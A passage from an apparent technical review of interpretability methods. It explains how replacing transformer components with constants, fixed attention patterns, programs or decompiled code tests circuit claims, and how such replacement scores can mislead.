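If both tests fail even with a well-chosen pattern, the natural next step is to replace the head's attention with an explicit rule that reads the prompt. For head C, the correct rule is "read the flagged position", which has an error of 0. An imperfect rule can easily do worse than the simpler replacements. Suppose the rule finds the flagged position on a fraction q of prompts and reads the other position on the rest. The two values differ by 2 half of the time, so each wrong choice costs 2 on average, and the rule's error is

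2(1 − q)

The rule has to be right on more than half of prompts to beat the best constant, and on more than three quarters to beat the average pattern. A rule that is right 70% of the time contains information about how head C works, but it scores worse than the average pattern, which does no selecting.

When a behaviour is rare, a rule must be more accurate to be useful. For head D, the rule has to specify when to copy position 2. Missing a trigger and copying without one each count as an error of 1, so the rule's error is the fraction of prompts on which it is wrong. The best constant already has an error of 0.1, so a rule must be right on more than 90% of prompts to be useful.

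The test should therefore compare a rule with the best constant and the best fixed pattern, not only with a deliberately bad rule. If the rule performs better, the margin shows how much the selection it describes contributes on these prompts.

### Keeping only copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to specify a real head's behaviour in this much detail. The head was L10H7, in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. Earlier researchers had found that it worked against the right answer on some narrow tasks. McDougall and colleagues propose that it does this because it discourages repetition. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers favour "love", and the head suppresses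 it, which raises the probability of "war".

A fixed pattern shouldn't be able to describe this, because where the head attends depends on what the earlier layers predict. The head's value and output weights fit the explanation. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts its own logit among the ten most suppressed. The query and key weights fit too. For 95.72% of tokens, a query containing a prediction of the token matches that token's key best. However, these calculations use idealised vectors, and the real residual stream contains much else.

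McDougall and colleagues therefore tried removing everything the head does except copy suppression. To restrict what the head writes, they kept only the part of each source token's contribution that lowers that token's own logit. To restrict where it reads, they kept the contributions of the 5% of source tokens predicted as most likely to come next and replaced all the others with their means. They found those tokens with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model.

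They measured how far each version moved the model's predictions from those of the intact model on ordinary web text. They considered only the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. The share of the effect preserved is

1 − (KL divergence with the restriction) / (KL divergence with the head's mean output)

This is the share recovered with the mean in place of the optimal constant, which can only raise the share or leave it unchanged.

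| What remained of the head | Share of its effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Only suppression of the source token itself | 81.1% |
| Only contributions from the most expected source tokens | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | 61% |

The 76.9% in the third row is the study's main result. The 95.2% shows that nearly all the important sources are tokens the model predicts will come next. It doesn't show that the strength of the prediction determines how much attention each source receives, because the head keeps its real attention weights on the tokens left after the second restriction.

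The last two rows test that stronger claim. McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention on each source token using only the part of the query that predicts that token, and left the head's value and output weights alone. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% when they also counted predictions of related words and fitted a scale and a bias for each token in the vocabulary. Many of the remaining failures involved capitalised words, which the real head attended to more than the recomputed version did. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the head suppresses a word, or by how much.

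Some of the effect lost under the first restriction may also be copy suppression in a broader sense. After "prisons", for example, the head may suppress "prison" even more than "prisons". In 42% of the cases examined, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a related form of the same word. A restriction that keeps only the source token's own direction loses part of the suppression of these related forms.

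In the same test on other heads in the last three layers, each restriction alone preserved more than half of the effect for many heads that nobody believes are copy suppressors. A high score under one restriction is therefore weak evidence for the explanation. With both restrictions applied, L10H7 scored higher than every other head, which is better evidence.

The share preserved also depends on how one measures the effect. With both restrictions, L10H7 kept 82% of its average benefit to the loss, but only 45% of the absolute change in loss on individual tokens. The head raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on, and these effects cancel in an average. The explanation therefore predicts the head's overall benefit better than its effect on a particular token.

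Like head D, L10H7 has much of its effect on a small part of the text. The 5% of tokens where it had the greatest effect accounted for half of the loss it removed, and about 80% of a sample from these tokens met the criteria for copy suppression. The explanation is most accurate where the head has the most effect. In the 1% of cases where replacing the head's output with its mean changed the predictions most, the two restrictions together preserved 88.1% of the effect.

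### Programs that supply the attention pattern

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automated the search for rules. They recorded the attention patterns of every head in four models and gave summaries of these patterns to a larger language model. The larger model then wrote short Python programs to reproduce the patterns from the text alone. A program might send all the attention to the previous token, or to the subject of the current verb. The head keeps its value and output weights, as in linear OV replacement, but its attention pattern can now change with the prompt.

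The programs read only the raw text, not the residual stream. A short program could find the flag in head C if it were a visible feature such as a capital letter. But if an earlier layer computed which position to flag, the program would have to repeat that computation. A head like L10H7, which responds to the predictions of earlier layers, is therefore a poor candidate for this method even if its behaviour is easy to describe in words.

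Hayes and colleagues scored each program by intersection over union (IoU). For the real pattern A and the program's pattern Â, this is

Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

Because each row of both patterns sums to 1, the IoU depends only on the fraction m of the attention that the program puts in the wrong place. The numerator is proportional to 1 − m and the denominator to 1 + m, so the IoU is (1 − m)/(1 + m). An IoU of 0.70 means that about 18% of the attention is misplaced.

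They then matched each head with the highest-scoring program in the whole library, whichever head it had been written for. For TinyLlama, this raised the average IoU from 0.28 to 0.67, and the best program was almost never the one the language model had written for that head. For GPT-2 Small, the average rose from 0.46 to 0.61. Elsewhere in the paper, the averages for the best programs are higher, at 74% and 69%. Many of the best programs are simple, and a large fraction of GPT-2's heads match programs that attend mainly to the first token.

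To test the programs inside the models, Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with their matching programs, starting with the best matches. They report that replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on simple children's stories by as little as 16% on average. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing 30–40% of the heads caused no significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads.

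Their own controls give reasons to doubt that conclusion. One control gave each head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical rule for a head that rests on the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. This shows that the attention pattern matters, but it is a low bar. A wrong pattern can make a head add information where it would normally add almost nothing, just as always copying position 2 gave head D nine times the error of the best constant. (Hayes and colleagues also note that their categories overlap too much to pass their own check that they are distinct, although the overlap should have made the wrong programs less harmful.)

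The more informative control zeroed the same heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, zeroing the heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues infer that the heads replaced first attend mostly to the first token and that the model performs almost as well without them.

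On the benchmarks, zeroing heads did about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly a third of TinyLlama's heads and half of GPT-2's had been replaced. For these two models, accuracy after replacing 30–40% of heads is therefore very weak evidence about whether the programs are right, since zeroing scored about the same over most of that range. The accuracies are also imprecise, because each comes from 200 questions, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points near 50%.

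The perplexity results are therefore the better evidence that some programs capture useful selection. Comparing the programs with fitted constants, a stricter control than zero, and with each head's own average pattern would show how much they capture. The second comparison would also show whether it helps for the pattern to change with the text, which it shouldn't for a previous-token head, for example.

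### Decompiling a whole transformer

Replacing attention with a program leaves the rest of the model as opaque as before. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to turn entire models into readable code. RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to transformer operations. A "select" instruction computes attention scores, an "aggregate" instruction uses them to average over positions, and an elementwise instruction transforms each position separately, as an MLP does.

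The starting point is an exact translation of the weights into a program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the model, such as "the token, as moved by the second head and then by the fifth". If layer normalisation were linear, the program would compute exactly what the model does. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, which makes the program too long to be useful to a human reader. For a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines.

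Huang and colleagues simplify the program in three steps:

1. They remove every connection the model can do without, putting a fitted constant in its place, and replace the varying scale in layer normalisation with a fixed one. The method adapts Li and Janson's search for small circuits.
2. They try to split each MLP into functions of a single variable, then swap these for known operations, such as one that picks out the largest entry in a vector.
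3. They try to replace the matrices that control attention and output with simple ones, such as a matrix that matches identical tokens or one that points to the previous position. Where none fits, they look for a sparse matrix of whole numbers.

They count the program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the model's predictions at every position where the model has to answer. The final program for the four-layer model above has three lines. A one-layer model trained on the same task yielded an equivalent program.

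In some of the programs, heads that pass linear OV replacement work together with heads that fail it. One model copies a string with no repeated tokens by using two heads in sequence. The first always attends to the previous position, which a fixed pattern could also do. The second is an induction head, and no fixed pattern could replace its attention. The pipeline found this mechanism without being set up to look for it.

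Another model predicts which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The head averages uniformly over everything so far, which gives the proportions of opening and closing brackets. An MLP then compares the two and allows the string to end only when they are equal. The head's attention can be fixed because it doesn't need to select anything, but an affine map can't reproduce the MLP's comparison, which is a threshold.

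Success depended largely on whether the model had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they obtained models that worked on the longer inputs. They could decompile all of these, but none of the models that failed on longer inputs. The other tasks involved 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Models for 14 of the languages worked on longer inputs, and they could decompile the models for nine of those.

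All five failures among the 14 occurred because the model stopped working properly when layer normalisation was made linear. This needn't mean that the models' algorithms were complicated. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not up to three. It seems unlikely that only the depth-three task lacks a simple solution. The model for that task probably used normalisation in its computation, so the failure reflects a limit of the language the method translates into.

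Retraining with different random seeds also showed that the models that generalize are not always the ones that can be turned into readable programs. On a task of copying strings with repeated tokens, all ten models worked on longer inputs, but the method could turn only seven into programs. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, it decompiled two of ten models, although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

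The successful programs aren't always fully explained. Ready-made operations replaced 34% of the selection matrices, 30% of the output matrices and 19% of the MLP functions. A person has to interpret the rest by inspecting their inputs and outputs. This is much easier than interpreting the original weights, because the rows and columns of the matrices usually correspond to tokens or positions, but the person can still misinterpret them.

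The 90% threshold also lets the method miss rare behaviour. The first step rewards shorter programs, so if a model follows a special rule on 5% of inputs, deleting the rule shortens the program, which can still pass the test. Head D would be at risk for the same reason. The threshold is stricter than it sounds for tasks with long answers, because a single wrong token makes the whole input count as a mismatch.

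Each of these models had at most four layers and learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that an entire language model could be written as a short program, because its training data are too varied. They cite induction heads as a reason to think that language models may contain small programs for particular tasks, but they haven't tried to extract one.

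## How a replacement score can mislead

Errors in a replacement score are rarely obvious. Code that alters the wrong values still returns a loss, and a head can seem dispensable only because another head compensated when the experimenter replaced it. Some errors make an important component seem unimportant, and others make an unimportant one seem important.

### Changing the wrong numbers

Inside an attention layer of GPT-2 Small, each of the 12 heads has its own block of 64 numbers until the output matrix mixes them. Setting the first 64 numbers of the layer's output vector to zero therefore removes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the first head's in place.

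Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, z₁ and z₂, and the output matrix turns these into the vector (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂). Removing the first head should leave (z₂, −z₂). Zeroing the first entry of the output vector instead leaves (0, z₁ − z₂), which still depends on both heads.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. Each prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, so that GPT-2 Small had to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, once with the faulty code and once correctly, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.057 and shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

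The same mistake would invalidate either replacement test. The experimenter has to either insert the substitute before the output matrix or subtract the head's full-width vector from the layer's output and add the new one. Experimenters can check their code for linear OV replacement by giving a head its own attention pattern from the same prompt. If the output then differs from the original by more than rounding error, the code is wrong.

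### Scores that cannot fall

GPT-2 Small answered none of Huang's 200 arithmetic questions correctly, so no replacement could lower its accuracy and every component would pass. The model completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, but accuracy can also miss damage here, because the right word can remain the top prediction even if its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The log-probability shows changes in both situations.

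Even a clear drop in performance means little without a comparison. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and measured them again on the other half, where zeroing one of them worsened performance by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. In 1,000 draws of each kind, no random set had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five.

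These controls don't show that the five heads are specialised for copying. Huang subtracted the heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying and compared the difference with that of random heads. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger run. Three of the five heads are also in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which need an earlier head to provide information about which token came before each one. Huang replaced the heads only with zero, so some of the effect may come from a missing bias. Replacing them with an optimal constant would show how much of the effect this explains.

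### Later components that make up for the loss

Self-repair makes a replacement look less harmful than it would if the rest of the model carried on as before. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the difference on the two-name task. They zeroed retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. A head's direct contribution is the amount its output adds to the logit difference between the names, at the normalisation scale of the intact run. If D is the direct contribution that the zeroed heads lost, and H is the fall in the logit difference at the output, then

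H = D − R − B − N

R is the part of the repair that comes from copy-suppression heads such as L10H7, which lower a name's logit less when earlier heads have stopped promoting it. B is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from R and 0.51 from B.

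Gupta and colleagues then removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and measured the results on 2,000 others. In a further run, they fixed the outputs of the copy-suppression heads and the heads that had responded most to their values in the intact model, so that these heads could not react to the removal.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responding heads held |
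|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In the three smallest models, the logit difference rose slightly after the damage. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that these models don't depend on their retrieval heads. The share recovered would be meaningless, because its denominator would be negative. In the larger models, most of the loss reached the output, so a component that passes in a small model may fail in a larger one.

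The ordinary gap includes other components' response to the replacement. Holding the responding later heads fixed brings the gap closer to what the component contributes in the intact model, which is what a circuit claim describes. But the gap still doesn't measure that contribution alone. In Pythia-2.8B, the fall was twice the amount removed, so preventing the response must have also disturbed other computations.

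### Each ablation as one dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is usually a counterweight that was present all along. Their models judged whether statements were true. Each statement x had a partner x′ with the same wording except for one detail that reversed its truth. Let m be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose of

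λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on the statement and 1 on its partner, so that m = 2 and Δ = −2. Zeroing the neuron is then a dose of −2, which is more extreme than using the partner's value. Replacing the activation with a dataset mean of 1.9 is a dose of −0.1. But if the activations are 2.6 on the statement and 2.4 on its partner, the same mean is a dose of −6. Any constant, including the optimal one, applies different doses to different prompts.

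In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of doses and measured how much each of 81 other units, mostly single neurons, then contributed. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero in 68 units and was negative in 52 of them, so those 52 supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two other doses with a median error of 9% of the unit's range, whereas a component that switched on only after the main signal failed would not respond linearly.

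*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes self-repair as dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. Its main example is the two-name circuit in GPT-2 Small, where three heads copy the right name and eight others serve as backups. Removing the three raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, so the backups were already active before the removal. Their response also grew as more of the main heads were removed. A negative slope fits these results at least as well as a switch does. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit, and seven followed the linear rule, each with a negative slope.

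The linear account is limited because Ahmad and colleagues selected units that write words related to truth or falsity and studied mainly one task. The response also levels off beyond a dose of −1, and zeroing can produce a dose in that range.

An experimenter can apply constant replacement gradually by inserting (1 − k)a + kc for k = ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, where a is the real output and c is the constant. Plotting the score against k shows whether the gap at full replacement also appears at partial replacement or only at the last step.

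### Interchangeable heads

Suppose two heads both write the same signal s, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A later layer adds their outputs and clips the sum to the range from −1 to 1, so the intact model outputs s. With 0 as the constant:

- One head replaced: clip(0 + s) = s, so the error is 0.
- Both heads replaced: clip(0 + 0) = 0, so the mean squared error is 1.

Replacing either head alone with a constant passes the test, but replacing both fails. Other constants would fail too, because the output would still be the same on every prompt.

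An intact twin head makes up for missing information but not for wrong information. If linear OV replacement uses a bad fixed attention pattern, and the first head therefore writes a +1 or −1 unrelated to s, the clipped sum is right half of the time and 0 otherwise, for an error of 0.5. The head then passes constant replacement but fails linear OV replacement. Someone who tested only this head might conclude that a bias could replace it, although the model needs one of the two heads to supply s.

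Single replacement changes one component and restores it before moving on to the next. Joint replacement changes a set of components in the same run. Cumulative replacement enlarges the set one component at a time and records the loss at every step, as Hayes and colleagues did with their programs. In the example, replacing the first head doesn't change the loss and replacing the second raises it by 1, whichever head goes first. The increase at each step therefore depends on the order and doesn't measure the importance of the component added at that step.

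Real heads show the same effect. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and removing the three main name-copying heads lowered it by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup heads lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each of the eleven heads alone.

Testing every combination is impractical, since GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples. Conditional co-ablation narrows the search by removing a known set of heads, measuring how much each remaining head matters with and without that set, and ranking the heads by the increase. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to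 about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage removing them does.

The method was less accurate in twelve further tests on several kinds of heads. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method can suggest which heads to replace together, but the experimenter still has to run the joint replacement.

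Redundancy varies with the task and the stage of training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two heads in Pythia-14M that help with ambiguous words. Early in training, zeroing both did much more damage than zeroing either one, but by the end, zeroing one of them did nearly as much damage as zeroing both. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things in four models, then repeated their search for backups. They found no compact replacement, though they could have missed a more diffuse one. By contrast, in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), removing several heads together produced a chosen impairment in 50 cases, and no head in those sets could produce it alone. This is partly because the search dropped any head it didn't need.

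Joint tests can also be applied to attention patterns. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives four, six or all eight heads in a layer uniform attention in the same run. The paper calls this mean ablation, but the heads keep their value and output weights and can still pass on information about the prompt. When a joint test replaces outputs with actual constants, Asiaee's results suggest that the experimenter should fit the constants jointly.

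### Small changes in method

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference on the two-name task. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with small variations. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%. The score fell when they used resampled outputs instead of means, and when they replaced activations at every position instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies. The score also increased with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

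The score also depends on whether the experimenter averages before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Dividing the averages gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. The share recovered has the same problem, so the experimenter should compute it from average losses and report the spread across prompts separately. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, scores on individual prompts ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of percent.

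Two methods can disagree because they test different claims. Miller and colleagues' example is a tiny hand-compiled transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same on every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zeroing destroys it. The right result depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the behaviour.

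Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is therefore useful evidence. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that zeroing selected heads, making their attention uniform, and zeroing whole MLPs all failed to change how well a model of gene activity predicted the effects of gene perturbations. These three results are more convincing together than one would be alone, as long as some other intervention does change the score. If none does, the metric may be insensitive.

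### Components that every task needs

A component can fail constant replacement on one task because it matters on all of them. Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* For each prompt, they used an attribution method to estimate which tenth of the heads and MLPs mattered most. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were in this top tenth on at least half of the task's prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 separate prompts. As a control, they zeroed random sets with the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs as the circuit.

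The circuits were consistent, with the task's circuit covering 88.6% of the components listed for a single prompt in the median case. For most tasks, zeroing this circuit lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set of components. But zeroing a different task's circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than zeroing the task's own. This difference rose to 29.4 points when Li and Subramani built the circuits from individual MLP neurons, but the circuit then covered only 3.9% of the neurons listed for a typical prompt.

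The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

Whole MLPs probably explain much of the missing specificity. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they replaced components with means or with zeros. Optimal constants would be a fairer test, because they cause less spoofing than means do. Whatever the constant, it takes little work to check whether a component's effect is specific by repeating the replacement on an unrelated task.

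### Errors that the average conceals

GPT-2 Small gives the wrong name on fewer than 1% of two-name prompts, so a circuit can score well on average without reproducing any of these errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits chose the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. They tested circuits found by hand and by three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. In a second task, a four-layer model predicted the next argument name in a Python function's documentation and was wrong about a third of the time. The table compares means and optimal constants as replacements for everything outside the circuit.

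| Task and circuit | Model right: mean | Model right: optimal | Model wrong: mean | Model wrong: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, manual | 99.5% | 100.0% | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| Two names, ACDC | 97.3% | 99.7% | 11.8% | 8.1% |
| Two names, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 99.8% | 41.7% | 44.0% |
| Two names, Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 99.2% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| Python, manual | 77.1% | 81.6% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
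| Python, larger ACDC | 67.7% | 83.4% | 53.3% | 41.5% |
| Python, smaller ACDC | 74.8% | 78.9% | 37.2% | 39.1% |
| Python, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 89.9% | 69.4% | 60.0% |

Optimal constants improved agreement on the model's right answers for all eight circuits. On its errors, they improved agreement for four circuits and reduced it for the other four. The rarity of errors may explain this difference on the two-name task, where only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for fitting were errors and the constants were chosen to minimise an average, but it can't explain the Python results. Errors also tend to be close calls, where a small disturbance changes the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that were equally close, the difference shrank on some tasks but persisted for every two-name circuit in the table.

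Zhang and colleagues searched for missing heads to restore to the manual two-name circuit and selected 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, restoring them raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to a median of only 29.3%. The selected heads therefore carry information that affects the model's answers, even though replacing them with means had barely reduced average performance.

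### A protocol for both tests

1. Check the code by giving a component its own output, or a head its own attention pattern, and confirm that the loss stays the same.
2. Use separate prompts to choose the components, to fit the constants and patterns, and to measure the result.
3. Measure log-probability or KL divergence, and confirm that at least one replacement changes it substantially.
4. Report the gaps for zero, the mean and the optimal constant next to the gap for the best fixed pattern.
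5. Repeat the test on random components of the same type from the same layers. If k of B random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For a component that passes, report how many of the random ones pass too.
6. Replace all the components that passed in one run, with constants fitted together. Then repeat the single replacements with the later components that respond most held at their intact outputs.
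7. Show the distribution of gaps across prompts as well as the average, with separate figures for prompts that the intact model gets right and wrong.

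## From a passed test to a claim about the mechanism

A researcher who replaces a component and finds the loss almost unchanged usually wants to conclude something about how the original model works. The argument needs four premises:

1. With the substitute in place, the model matches the original on the test distribution.
2. The measure would have shown any difference that matters to the claim.
3. The substitute is simple, and the researcher fixed it without using the results that test it.
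4. A component that such a substitute can replace has the substitute's simple role.

The conclusion is that the component has the simple role in this behaviour. The experiment can establish the match, and careful design can make the measure and the substitute trustworthy. But running the same test on more prompts can't establish the last premise, because it is a general principle.

### A match on too few kinds of prompt

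A narrow prompt set can make a component's role look constant when it actually depends on the input. Head C reads whichever position carries a flag, but it passed the test with a fixed attention pattern when the flag was in the same position in every prompt. Real components may also do different jobs on different kinds of text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this as a reason to study individual weights on the full training distribution instead of on one task.

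The best reply is that the conclusion applies to the stated behaviour, not to all text. But that description can still be broader than the prompts justify, for example "completing names" when every sentence came from a single template.

An experimenter can also test the simple role on much broader text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In one model, they found a head that helps close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An earlier MLP marks the opening quote and records whether it is single or double. The head uses the mark to find the quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

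The head's query seemed to be the same on every prompt for this task. To check, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant value and measured the loss on the whole training distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the head's output. The constant query therefore kept about 82% of the head's benefit on general code, including code unrelated to closing strings. The loss of the other 18% suggests that the query varies usefully on some inputs.

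Predicting new errors is a harder test of an explanation than matching old answers. In another model, Gao and colleagues studied what determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. They proposed that an early head spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text and averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and that a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If so, a long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list should make it close too many. The full model made both mistakes. A model that accurately counted open brackets could have matched the original prompts equally well but wouldn't have made these errors.

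### A measure that favours the wrong substitute

An insensitive measure can miss a difference, but a sensitive one such as KL divergence can also mislead. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components or connections. They replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from other prompts and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. On separate prompts, they then measured how often the circuit gave the intact model's answer, or the correct answer for a task that involves comparing years. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on this second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

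The two measures test different things, so some of these disagreements are not errors. Suppose the intact model gives two names probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but ranks the other name higher. A second circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 ranks the same name higher as the model does, but has a divergence of 0.49. The first circuit is the better match if the claim is about the model's confidence, and the second is better if the claim is about its answer.

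Close calls can't easily explain the largest differences. When Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to a known circuit for the year task and replaced everything else with zero, the worse circuit had the better KL divergence in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, its accuracy was lower by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replaced signals, which make the remaining components work under conditions that never arise in the intact model. In 96 of 100 persistent cases that they selected, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the incorrect ranking. This is good evidence that the altered conditions can cause the problem, but because the cases were selected, it doesn't show how often they do.

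These results concern whole circuits, where the experimenter replaces most of the model. Replacing one component disturbs the rest much less. If the KL divergence is very close to zero on nearly every prompt, the original and modified models must also give the same answers there, except where the original was almost undecided. The objection is therefore weak against a single replacement with a tiny KL divergence, but much stronger when a researcher uses a score to choose between two mediocre substitutes.

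### A substitute that memorises

A constant, or a head's own OV map with a fixed pattern, has little room to imitate a complicated function by accident. A flexible fitted substitute has much more. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which a transcoder matches a network's outputs by a different route. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU neurons per number:

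|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Olah trained the transcoder to reproduce these outputs with as few active neurons as possible. On random inputs, it learned almost exactly the same pairs of neurons. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra neuron that responded to this input and produced the entire answer, although the original network treats that input like any other. The preference for few active neurons rewarded this memorisation because it let one active neuron replace three.

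The two networks can agree on the memorised input and still respond differently to a small change. Suppose the transcoder's extra neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and its ordinary neurons stay off for inputs near the memorised one. For the input (1, 1, 1), both networks return (1, 1, 1). For (0.9, 1, 1), the original returns (0.9, 1, 1) but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because the extra neuron adds the same value to all three outputs.

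This suggests comparing the networks' Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, and the memorising neuron disappeared, though some other neurons were still slightly wrong. Olah calls the work very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all its claims. A transcoder might also learn to imitate the right derivatives without using the right mechanism. Olah also points out that an ordinary transcoder has limited freedom to diverge, because it has to reproduce the model's real internal values after every layer it replaces.

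Cross-layer transcoders, which write to several later layers at once, can also hide the order in which a model computes things, even when they match its behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model of logical operations whose mechanism is known, where the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

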